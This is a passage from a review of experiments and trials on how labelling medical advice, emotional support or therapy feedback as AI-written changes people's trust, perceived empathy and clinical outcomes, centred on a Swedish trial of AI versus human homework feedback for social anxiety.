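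The second experiment, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, gave the same pattern. This time participants also rated how willing they were to follow the advice, and they were less willing if they thought AI had a part in it (d of at least 0.31). They could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, and 19.3% did so with the doctor's label, 18.5% with the AI label and 22.9% with the joint label. These differences could be due to chance. Saving the link was the only behaviour measured, but it shows curiosity about a tool more than willingness to follow its advice.

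Later experiments have mostly confirmed the loss, and one found it even when a physician used AI only for administration. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician who either used no AI or used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Any mention of AI lowered the physician's ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points with no AI, 3.32 with AI for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. The differences between the three uses were not significant.

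The evidence on doctors who work with AI is mixed, though. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reviews such experiments and notes that in some, participants accepted a doctor with AI support as readily as a doctor alone. One proposed reason for the reluctance seen in others is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an algorithm will overlook what is particular to one's case. If that is right, patients should be less reluctant when they can see that a doctor has considered their circumstances, and the exact description of the doctor's role would matter a good deal.

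*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared the label with other things that make advice believable. The researchers gave 1,502 American adults three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. One was trying to lower her cholesterol, one had chest discomfort and one was thinking about freezing her eggs. Participants read that the advice came from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In the first two conversations, the researchers also varied whether the advice matched common sense. For example, the person with chest discomfort was told either to go straight to an emergency department or, in a case where a heart attack was unlikely, to treat acid reflux.

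On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. The AI nurse's special medical training did not make its advice more credible than ChatGPT's. Advice that fitted common sense scored 3.46 and advice that went against it 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between human and AI. On a four-point scale of whether the person should follow the advice, the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.15 points and conflict with common sense lowered them by 0.28. A clinic might therefore lose more compliance by giving sound but surprising advice without an explanation than by disclosing that the advice came from an AI. Compared with the cholesterol case, the chest-pain case showed no larger drop for the AI label but more than twice the drop for surprising advice.

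Landrum and colleagues also asked about medical scepticism, with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), and Landrum and colleagues conclude that AI may redistribute trust in health advice as well as reduce it. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. More sceptical participants also rated the human nurse as slightly less competent (r = −0.08), but that could be chance. Still, people who avoid doctors are among those most likely to get no care at all without an AI, so a smaller label penalty in that group would be useful.

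### Why blind studies favour AI and labelled studies favour people

People often prefer what the AI wrote when they aren't told who the author is. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (MIT Media Lab, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions and doctors' answers to them from the online service HealthTap, and had GPT-3, a language model several generations older than today's, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers high in accuracy and 44% low.

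Shekar and colleagues recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and no less confident when they were wrong. In the second, participants rated answers without any information about the author:

| Kind of answer | Rated as valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
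|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants rated accurate AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They rated inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors', and were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds. The doctors' answers were fairly easy to outperform, since many were hasty, some had spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand. But people with no medical training evidently could not tell a good AI answer from a poor one by reading it.

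In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues added a label at random: "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". The labels made little difference. The main exception was that participants trusted the accurate AI answers more under the doctor's label than under the other two. The overall result seems to conflict with Reis and colleagues, but the test was much weaker. With about 33 people per label, it had only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant loss of the size Reis and colleagues measured.

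Physicians were also sensitive to who wrote the answers. Those who rated the answers blind saw no significant difference between the doctors' answers and the AI's, while those who knew who wrote them rated the AI's as less accurate, weaker and less complete. The two groups consisted of different physicians, which may explain part of the gap.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both who wrote an answer and who it was attributed to. They used 65 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum where physicians volunteer answers, with one physician's answer and one ChatGPT answer to each. Each of 1,454 participants imagined being the patient, read one answer with a label that named its author correctly or incorrectly, and rated the answer from 1 to 5.

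| Actual source | Stated source | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |

When both texts carried the physician label, the chatbot's text was rated 1.07 points higher on empathy than the physicians' text. Labeling the chatbot's text correctly lowered its rating by 0.35 points. The net effect of openly replacing the physician with the chatbot was therefore a 0.72-point rise in perceived empathy, and the same calculation gives a 0.46-point rise in trust. The AI label lowered ratings of the physicians' text by about as much, and the interaction between text and label was not significant. Blind studies measure something close to the first effect and label studies measure the second, so their results can point in opposite directions and both be correct.

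The size of that sum depends on the human in the comparison. Students who coded the answers without knowing who had written them found the chatbot's more validating, more collaborative and much less hurried than the physicians'. Those physicians were answering strangers unpaid, between other jobs, and are easier to outperform than a therapist who has read Maria's homework every week.

The label effect in this experiment is also less certain than the content effect. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded more than a thousand for failing checks, including one on the stated author. Of those who remained, 978 had the physician label and only 476 had the chatbot label. If failed checks caused this imbalance, the two groups were no longer comparable.

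Readers still form beliefs about who wrote a text when its source is hidden. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, two groups of raters judged unlabelled transcripts of therapy sessions. Raters who knew therapy well could identify the AI sessions and disliked them, while inexperienced raters could not and preferred the AI. Licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* did no better than chance at guessing whether AI or an expert had written psychological advice, but still favoured whatever they believed an expert had written. Blinded results from people new to therapy may therefore not hold for patients with years of experience of it.

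### Messages of comfort

Studies of emotional support are closer to psychotherapy than studies of medical advice are, and their participants often describe their own troubles instead of imagining someone else's. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a complicated situation in their lives. They then sent each participant a reply from a human or an AI and labelled it as one or the other, not always truthfully. Participants felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that participants felt equally heard by both when the labels were true, so the two effects cancelled out in this case.

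*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that held the text constant. An AI wrote every reply to people's emotional situations, and the researchers attributed some of the replies to humans. People who thought a human had replied found the message more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held for short and long replies, immediate and delayed ones, and several language models.

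The loss from the AI label occurred mainly in replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. A sentence such as "my heart goes out to you" presumably sounds hollow from a program, while an observation about what someone wrote depends less on who makes it. Comments on Maria's homework are mostly observations of this kind, so an AI label might do less harm to her feedback than to a more intimate therapy.

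Participants also rated supposedly human replies lower when they suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped. The researchers did not randomise this suspicion, so some participants may have suspected AI because they already found a reply cold or generic. If the suspicion did lower the ratings, a therapist who uses AI without disclosing it could still incur the penalty.

An openly labelled AI's lead over humans in rated empathy depends on which humans it is compared with. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, always told participants truthfully whether a human or an AI had written each message. When undergraduate assistants wrote the human messages, participants rated the AI's as 0.83 points more empathic. In the next study, the human messages came from trained crisis responders or from people whose messages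 graders had judged highly empathic, and the AI's lead shrank to 0.18 points.

Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain had 84 clinical psychology students read excerpts from real therapy sessions and excerpts written by a customised ChatGPT. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* that the students first rated the AI's excerpts higher on empathy, professionalism and correctness. When they read the excerpts again with the labels swapped, they preferred whatever was labelled human, including the AI's text. After the researchers revealed who had written each excerpt, the students rated the human therapists higher. But every student went through the phases in the same order, so by the end they knew that the experiment was about AI and that its labels could be false. Future therapists also have a professional reason to prefer human therapists.

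A label can change what people say as well as how they rate the answer. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and their colleagues had 22 adults chat with two identical chatbots that followed a script about health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. According to *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), participants wrote longer answers to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, although most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too.

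Laban infers that the introduction itself, more than any belief that Sam was human, prompted people to open up. If so, the stated source would matter even to patients who do not believe it. Other explanations are possible because Sam had a person's name and D12 had something like a serial number, so the introductions differed in friendliness as well as humanity. The sample was also very small, and participants who noticed the contrast may have guessed what the researchers expected. However, participants rated D12 as slightly friendlier than Sam and expressed stronger emotions to it.

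All of these participants had a message or a conversation in front of them. People who judge the idea of AI in therapy in the abstract are far more negative. In an August 2026 study by Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell, which Psychiatric News summarises in *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*, 201 adults rated scenarios in which a therapist either used no AI or used it to help with what they said to the patient. On a scale from 1 to 7, therapy without AI scored 6.57 for acceptability. The scores for therapy with AI follow from the reductions in the summary:

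| | AI used openly | AI used secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 3.68 | 1.77 |
| Live video or phone session | 3.48 | 1.92 |

Willingness to stay in therapy followed a similar pattern and was lowest when the therapist used AI secretly. Even open use lowered the average by about three points, to below the middle of the scale, whereas the labels on finished messages lowered ratings by only a fraction of a point. One reason may be that participants in the other experiments could see that the message was decent, while Shaw and Bell's participants had to imagine one. Another may be that the scenario made the AI look like an intrusion into the patient's existing relationship with a human therapist.

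The respondents were not patients, and someone who has waited six months for a therapist might object less. People familiar with therapy chatbots were also slightly more positive about open use. Still, the gap between open and secret use, about 1.9 points for text chat and 1.6 for live sessions, shows how badly patients might react if they later learned of secret use.

### People who want an AI listener

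People often have some choice about whom they talk to, which the label experiments leave out. Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and then to draw a supportive message from one of two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants chose the human deck in 57% to 62% of trials across three studies, yet rated the AI's messages higher when they chose those. Because participants received messages only from the deck they chose, these studies can't show how people respond to a source they did not want, which is often the situation of patients in a stretched health service.

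*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that recruited 1,951 people. All participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The first experiment stopped there. In the other two, a computer then assigned people to an AI or a human listener regardless of their choice and told them truthfully which one they had. They exchanged messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathic. After exclusions, the analysis included 944 people who had shared an experience.

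Between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI, the reverse of what Wenger and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation with a stranger makes people worry more about being judged than a single written message does. Their other data fit this explanation. People who chose the AI thought a human would be about as supportive but much more judgemental. People who chose a human thought both would be equally non-judgemental but the human far more supportive. Expected support and expected judgement were the two strongest predictors of the choice. Maria, who has social anxiety, could plausibly be in the first group.

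The conversations went best for people who wanted an AI listener and got one. On a seven-point scale, they were 1.22 points more satisfied than people who wanted an AI but talked to a human, and 1.30 points more satisfied than people who wanted a human and got one. They also felt more empathy from their listener and enjoyed the conversation more. Among people who talked to a human, having wanted one made no significant difference.

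Shi and colleagues had a language model score the empathy in the AI's messages to check whether it had been more empathetic toward the people who wanted it. The scores were nearly the same for both groups. The groups differed in how they received the messages, as a contextual account of treatment would predict.

People who had wanted a human but were openly given the AI did no worse, on anything the researchers measured, than people who had wanted a human and got one. They rated empathy and enjoyment similarly and were 0.52 points more satisfied, so "better only when chosen" does not mean that the AI was worse when it was not chosen. But the human alternative was an untrained stranger who wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57.

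The experiments also don't show that offering a choice makes AI support work better. Shi and colleagues randomised the listener but not the choice, and people who pick an AI probably liked AI already. To test this, researchers would have to offer a choice to only some people. Either way, a clinic can identify the patients who will get the most from an AI by asking what they prefer.

The assignment had some flaws. Participants went to the AI if the system could not pair them with a human within three minutes, and the researchers excluded more conversations from the human condition than from the AI condition because one party had sent too few messages. Shi and colleagues report that the results barely changed when they included everyone who had held a conversation.

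### Preferences after talking to an AI

After the five-minute conversation, participants said whether they would prefer to talk to an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call the choice "path-dependent", meaning that one experience makes another of the same kind more likely, and warn that this could gradually draw people away from human support.

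The group sizes in the paper complicate that warning. Among people who talked to an AI, 68% had wanted one beforehand, and that share rose by only about two percentage points. Among those who talked to a human, 62% had wanted an AI beforehand, and that share fell by almost 17 points. Most of the gap therefore opened because talking to a stranger was less frightening than people had feared, and participants did rate their human listeners as much less judgemental than they had expected. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions, so the shifts are approximate, but path dependence seems to favour humans at least as strongly as it favours AI.

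The evidence for a shift towards AI is stronger in the group's fourth study, run with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name more than one kind of partner.

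| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Participants' preferences shifted when they talked to the chatbot about themselves but hardly changed when they discussed impersonal topics, so using the chatbot was not enough by itself to shift them. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI afterwards, but the researchers did not randomise the chatbot's behaviour, and people who were warming to it may have invited more validation.

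After a month of daily use, three-quarters of participants would still choose a human. The analysis included fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and people who keep using a chatbot every day are probably the ones who like it. The study had no group without a chatbot, and it recorded whom people said they would prefer, not whom they turned to. Even so, the findings are a reason to treat surveys of patients' willingness to accept AI as provisional, because someone who would refuse an AI therapist today might accept one after a few weeks of using a chatbot for other purposes.

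### From a reader's impression to a patient's health

These experiments suggest that an AI label would make treatment less effective only if lower ratings lead to worse results. Even if they do, the effect on symptoms could be very small. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of perceived empathy causes symptoms to improve by 0.3 standard deviations, an invented figure. The label effect of 0.27 that Reis and colleagues found would then reduce the improvement by 0.08 standard deviations. That is less than one point on the 68-point anxiety scale that Hlynsson and colleagues used, well inside their margin of 3.32.

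The calculation leaves out people who refuse. If Maria declines the programme because an AI runs it, she loses the whole benefit. Shaw and Bell's result may therefore matter more than the finer differences in perceived empathy, even though their respondents had no therapy to give up. Stated intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour, and only trials that count completed modules or doses taken can show how many people would leave.

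It also doesn't account for changes over time. Most participants read one message or talked for five minutes, while Maria would get feedback for nine weeks. The penalty might fade as the feedback proves useful, or grow if the comments begin to sound alike. The 28-day study makes fading somewhat more plausible, but it tracked preferences, not the effect of a label.

Reis and colleagues also excluded 9.4% of the people in their second experiment for misremembering the label, and Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not name the source, so the results come from people who noticed the label. Real patients may skim past a line at the bottom of a message, which would weaken the effect, or they may be ill and frightened and pay close attention to who is answering.

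Brief written messages may also be the wrong format for measuring what a therapist adds. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, collected replies to people who had received abusive messages online. Participants rated the AI's replies as more validating than those of licensed mental health professionals (5.25 against 4.07 points), but the professionals did no better than untrained people (4.38). If training makes no difference to a single short reply, comparing such replies cannot show what patients would lose without a trained therapist.

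Higher ratings are not always good for patients. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, people were about as ready to follow inaccurate answers as accurate ones. A label that made them check an inaccurate answer with a doctor would lower their trust and improve their care, but in an experiment that measured only trust, this would look like a loss. To distinguish lost benefit from useful caution, researchers need to randomly assign the stated source to patients in real treatment and measure their symptoms.

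## Trials that separate the true source from the stated one

Hardly any trials with patients in real treatment have separated the true source from the stated one. The most complete attempt is the crossed trial of weekly homework feedback by Hlynsson and colleagues.

### How the Swedish trial worked

Between August 2025 and April 2026, the researchers screened 366 people and randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety disorder to six groups. Their average age was 41, and 77% were women. The trial excluded people who had severe depression, were at significant risk of suicide or were receiving another psychological treatment.

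| Group | Who wrote the feedback | Who patients heard had written it | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI feedback | AI | AI | 44 |
| Open human feedback | Human | Human | 45 |
| AI presented as human | AI | Human | 44 |
| Human presented as AI | Human | AI | 43 |
| Self-help | Nobody | – | 44 |
| Waiting list | Nobody (no treatment for nine weeks) | – | 43 |

All patients except those on the waiting list worked through the same nine modules, which followed a Swedish self-help manual. The label therefore applied only to the roughly weekly comments on their homework.

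Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback, ten of them psychology students in the last semester of their clinical training. They knew that some patients would think an AI had written their comments, but not which patients, so they could not adjust their tone. In the AI groups, an OpenAI model (o4 in the first weeks, then GPT-5.1) drafted the comments, with instructions to match a human therapist's style and clinical content. A psychologist checked the drafts but never changed one, so the trial compares a model's own words with a therapist's. A chatbot running alone would not have that check.

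Participants rated their social anxiety every week on the Social Phobia Inventory, a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning more anxiety. The average score at the start was 40.5.

### Expectations before treatment

Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the treatment twice, once imagining that a human therapist would write the feedback and once imagining that an AI would. Among the 349 people who answered, the average score was 35.0 for the human version and 30.0 for the AI version, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. The human version was more credible to 74% of them, and the AI version to 14%. Of the 263 participants asked which kind of feedback they would choose, 49% said they would prefer a human, 13% preferred AI, and most of the rest did not mind.

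This gap is more than twice as large as the label effects Reis and colleagues found in ratings of medical answers. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each person in the Swedish trial rated both sources side by side, which makes a preference easier to express. They were also judging an idea rather than a finished message, as Shaw and Bell's respondents were.

### Why the result is neither equivalence nor inferiority

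Patients improved considerably with either kind of feedback. Among those who filled in the final questionnaire, the average anxiety score was 28.2 after AI feedback and 24.2 after human feedback. The main analysis used every weekly score, including those of patients who later dropped out, and adjusted for the missing data. In that analysis, anxiety scores at the end of treatment were an estimated 1.15 points higher with AI feedback (95% confidence interval −3.62 to 5.91).

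What this result supports depends on where the whole interval lies, and the researchers' margin of 3.32 points sets the limits.

| Claim about AI feedback | Where the interval would have to lie | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse than human feedback | Entirely above 0 | It starts at −3.62 |
| It is non-inferior | Entirely below 3.32 | It reaches 5.91 |
| It is equivalent | Entirely between −3.32 and 3.32 | It extends past both limits |

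None of the claims holds. The estimate of 1.15 is 2.17 points below the non-inferiority margin, and its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary from trial to trial) is 2.41 points. The estimate is therefore only 0.90 standard errors below the margin, which gives a p-value of 0.19. The non-inferiority test requires about 1.97 standard errors, or a p-value below 0.025. The usual equivalence test uses a slightly narrower interval, from about −2.8 to 5.1, which still extends above the upper limit.

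The results therefore do not show that AI feedback matched the therapists, or that it fell short. The non-inferiority test failed, so the researchers could not rule out a meaningful loss, and the interval included zero, so they could not demonstrate a loss either.

Hlynsson and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gave a 79% probability that the true difference is within the margin, 17% that AI feedback is worse by more than the margin and 4% that it is better by more than the margin. The difference is therefore probably small, but if it is large, it probably favours humans.

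The estimate also depends on how the analysis treats missing data. Among only the 96 patients with a final score, the difference grew to 3.12 points (−1.24 to 7.48), almost as large as the margin. The researchers rightly trust this figure less, because patients who stay to the end may differ from those who leave. But the main analysis assumes that patients who left would have fared like others with similar recorded scores.

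### The effect of the stated source

Patients told that an AI wrote their feedback finished 0.73 points less anxious than those told that a human wrote it, with an interval from 5.52 points less anxious to 4.06 points more. The estimated label effect, as defined in the first section, is therefore slightly positive, but the data are consistent with no effect. The estimated interaction between actual and stated source was also close to zero (−0.32), but its interval, from −9.90 to 9.26, is too wide to rule out a large interaction in either direction.

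For a clinic considering openly replacing its therapists with AI, the relevant figure is the sum of the two effects. In this analysis, patients did 1.11 points worse when the feedback actually came from AI and 0.73 points better when it was labeled as AI, so those with open AI feedback did an estimated 0.38 points worse than those with open human feedback. This estimate uses only two of the four feedback groups, so its uncertainty is larger, roughly six or seven points either way.

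The previous section's rough calculation suggested that lower perceived empathy might reduce the benefit of treatment by less than one point on this scale. The Swedish trial was far too small to detect an effect of that size, but it does make a label effect of more than about four points unlikely. Four points is about 30% of the 13.64 points by which the treatment groups beat the waiting list.

The label did not seem to cause a nocebo effect either. Patients ticked which of 20 negative effects they had experienced, such as more anxiety or the return of painful memories. Those told that the feedback came from an AI reported 3.9 on average, and those told that it came from a human reported 4.2. Many of these effects are to be expected in a therapy that asks people to face their fears.

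### Many patients doubted what they heard

At the end of treatment, 92 patients guessed whether an AI or a human had written to them, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Actual source | Stated source | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 22.3 |

The stated source shifted patients' beliefs by an average of 20 points on a 100-point scale, but probably few patients were certain. Those correctly told that a human was writing to them were barely on the human side of the scale. Those who received AI feedback presented as human-written leaned towards thinking it came from an AI. This group was meant to show how AI feedback works when patients believe a human wrote it, but they largely did not believe that.

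The labels moved patients' beliefs only a fifth of the way between certainty that a person wrote the comments and certainty that a machine did, which weakens the evidence against a label effect. The belief ratings are also imperfect, because patients gave them after treatment, and those who had not improved may have concluded that the comments came from a machine.

Patients also had a good reason to be suspicious, since they had consented to possible deception when they joined.

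### Alliance and later improvement

Patients who received feedback rated the therapeutic alliance every week on a six-item questionnaire, and the ratings rose during treatment. Those told that an AI wrote the feedback rated the alliance 0.65 points lower, with an interval from 2.86 points lower to 1.57 higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The actual source of the feedback made no significant difference either.

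The researchers then tested whether alliance predicts improvement or follows it. They divided treatment into three phases and, for the 86 patients with complete data, used scores from one phase to predict those in the next. Each extra point of alliance predicted 0.11 points less anxiety in the following phase (p = 0.037). Lower anxiety did not predict a better alliance later (p = 0.26). These results fit the view that a good alliance helps patients recover, and are evidence against the idea that patients simply like their therapist more once they feel better.

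The evidence that alliance causes improvement is thin. The link would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It also comes from comparing different people, so a trait such as optimism could make someone both rate the alliance highly and improve faster. A method that separates stable differences between people from changes within a person did not work with so few patients. Even if alliance does cause improvement, the label had little effect on anxiety through alliance. Multiplying the label's estimated effect on alliance (0.65 points) by 0.11 gives a loss of 0.07 points on the 68-point anxiety scale by the next phase.

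### Did the feedback help at all?

Patients who worked through the modules without feedback did as well as those who received it, finishing 0.96 points less anxious (interval from 6.60 points less anxious to 4.69 points more). If the modules and exercises produced all the improvement and the weekly comments none, it would make no difference who wrote the comments or who patients thought had written them. The trial would then find similar results for AI and human feedback even if AI were far worse than therapists at the kind of support that does matter.

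Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that their trial may have lacked assay sensitivity for feedback, meaning the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. They also caution against concluding that patients can do without support. Only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave a final score, and if those who stayed were mainly the ones coping well, the results overstate how well self-help worked. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite earlier research that found slightly better results with human guidance than with technological guidance.

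### Other reasons for caution

The researchers planned to recruit 480 people but stopped at 263, which left only a 50% to 60% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority. Recruiting all 480 would probably not have settled the question if the estimate had stayed at 1.15 points, because the upper end of the interval would still have been above four. Only 96 of the 176 patients who were due feedback gave a final score, 48 for each actual source.

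Hlynsson and colleagues registered the trial on 9 April 2026, the month recruitment ended. Registration before a trial starts lets outsiders check that the researchers chose the main outcome and the margin before seeing any results. Hlynsson and colleagues report where they departed from the registered plan and say they fixed the margin in advance, but outsiders cannot confirm that from a registration this late.

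The advertisements mentioned AI, so people who would refuse AI feedback probably stayed away. Of those who took part, 83% already used AI. The researchers pooled all the human feedback without accounting for differences between the 13 therapists. Carlbring, the senior researcher, has received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the AI feedback.

### Low credibility, similar results

Patients expected AI feedback to be less credible, but the researchers found no evidence afterwards that it had helped them less. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the main barrier to AI-supported therapy may therefore be patients' expectations rather than its effectiveness. They contrast this with the escitalopram experiment, in which a false description did change the outcome.

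The researchers offer possible explanations but did not test them. The ratings may have reflected general opinions about AI that patients set aside once treatment began. Patients may not have believed the labels firmly enough for their expectations to have an effect. Or, in a structured programme with written comments, patients may pay more attention to a comment's content than to who signed it.

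The last explanation is the most encouraging for clinics, and the second is the hardest to dismiss, given the belief ratings. A simpler possibility is that the credibility ratings reflect how people imagined a human and an AI, while the outcomes depend mostly on modules that were the same for everyone. A patient like Maria could think poorly of AI feedback, skim it, do the exercises and get better.

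Expectations can still decide who starts treatment, though, and about half of even these participants would have preferred a human.

### A chatbot and student counsellors, both presented as AI

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, kept the stated source constant and varied only the actual one. They recruited 90 people in China aged 18 to 27, nearly all of them students, with posters that offered an experience of AI psychotherapy. Thirty chatted with a therapy chatbot and 30 with trained student counsellors, for two hours a week over four weeks. The researchers told both groups that their therapist was an AI. The other 30 received no treatment.

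The trial therefore estimates the content effect under an AI label, Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, AI), and cannot show what the label does. Huang and colleagues measured anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21. Their baseline scores and reported changes give these averages:

| Group | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.97 | 5.97 | 6.04 |
| Student counsellors | 9.17 | 7.77 | 5.60 |
| No treatment | 8.77 | 7.67 | 7.97 |

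Anxiety fell by 1.93 points with the chatbot and 3.57 with the counsellors, and the chatbot's users stopped improving after two weeks. Neither group ended significantly better than untreated people. The counsellors' group improved more partly because it started with worse anxiety. It began 1.2 points above the chatbot's group and finished only 0.4 below it.

The two groups differed much more in how much they felt they had benefited than in their symptoms. On a 15-to-75 scale of perceived benefit, chatbot users averaged 53.97 and the counsellors' clients 63.67, a gap of almost one standard deviation. Both groups thought they had talked to an AI, so the label cannot explain the gap. In interviews, chatbot users complained of a formulaic style and the counsellors' clients more often said they had felt emotionally supported, which suggests that the quality of the conversation made the difference.

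The chatbot ran on the October 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and no clinician reviewed its messages before it sent them. The models in the Swedish trial were several generations newer, so the results of one trial are a poor guide to the other. The chatbot's weak effect on anxiety was not unusual. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found no benefit for anxiety over control groups in eight studies.

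The human side of the comparison had problems too. The counsellors were undergraduates, not qualified therapists, and their training included learning how an AI communicates so that clients would not notice the deception. A reviewer objected, in the published *Review Reports*, that this probably suppressed the empathy and flexibility that distinguish human therapy. Clients remarked on mechanical language more often with the counsellors than with the chatbot. Huang and colleagues accept the criticism and conclude that the real gap between a human therapist and their chatbot may be larger than the one they measured.

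The reviewers' other main objection was that the first version of the paper analysed only the 87 people who finished. In that analysis, the counsellors' clients did better than the untreated group (p = 0.009), but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included the three people who had dropped out (p = 0.091). The researchers had selected these 90 people from a larger project by criteria they set afterwards, so they present the trial as exploratory.

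### Other experiments with a true and a stated source

Few health care studies fully cross the actual source with the stated one. Ruben and colleagues did so for written answers, but their participants only imagined being patients. Apart from the Swedish trial, there seems to be only one such study in which people dealt with the source themselves, *It's Only a Computer* (2014) by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues. Adults answered health-screening questions from an animated on-screen interviewer, and either a computer or a hidden person chose what it said. Independently, the researchers told participants either that the interviewer was automated or that someone in another room was operating it.

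People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged (16.54 against 18.61 on the researchers' scale) and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a human or a computer was actually in control had no detectable effect on either. It affected only usability ratings, which were higher with a human operator, probably because the automated version made more mistakes. The final analysis covered 154 of the 239 people recruited, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who did not believe what they were told about who was in control.

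Here an AI label helped, which could matter to people who fear scrutiny as Maria does. The chatbot study that Dolan reported found the opposite, as people wrote more to "Sam", the supposed human. The results may differ because of what the human label implied. Gratch and colleagues told people that a stranger could see and hear them, whereas Sam only exchanged typed messages. Gratch and colleagues also measured how people said they felt, not how much they disclosed.

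Two recent experiments varied only the stated source but measured more than people's opinions of a text. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (Keung and So, 2025), 110 adults in Hong Kong had a 50-minute counselling chat with GPT-4. Those who knew it was an AI rated the support about half a standard deviation lower than those who thought they had a human counsellor. Participants still reported less stress after the chat.

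In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who held a conspiracy belief about COVID-19 debate it with a chatbot, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or a human. Confidence in the belief fell by about 7 percentage points when the chatbot was introduced as an AI and by about 13 when it was introduced as a human. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the difference.

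That result needs some caution because the researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human, and removed nobody comparable from the AI group. The people removed were similar in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more sceptical in general and harder to persuade. An earlier experiment with the same method, on conspiracy theories of all kinds, found no meaningful difference between the labels.

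### From lower ratings to worse outcomes

Together these trials confirm that people think less of care from an AI, but they cast doubt on whether this opinion always worsens outcomes. In the Swedish trial, people expected less of AI feedback, yet the label had no detectable effect on anxiety, side effects or even patients' ratings of the alliance. A label may affect ratings of a relationship over eight weeks less than ratings of a single message, because patients gain their own experience of the feedback.

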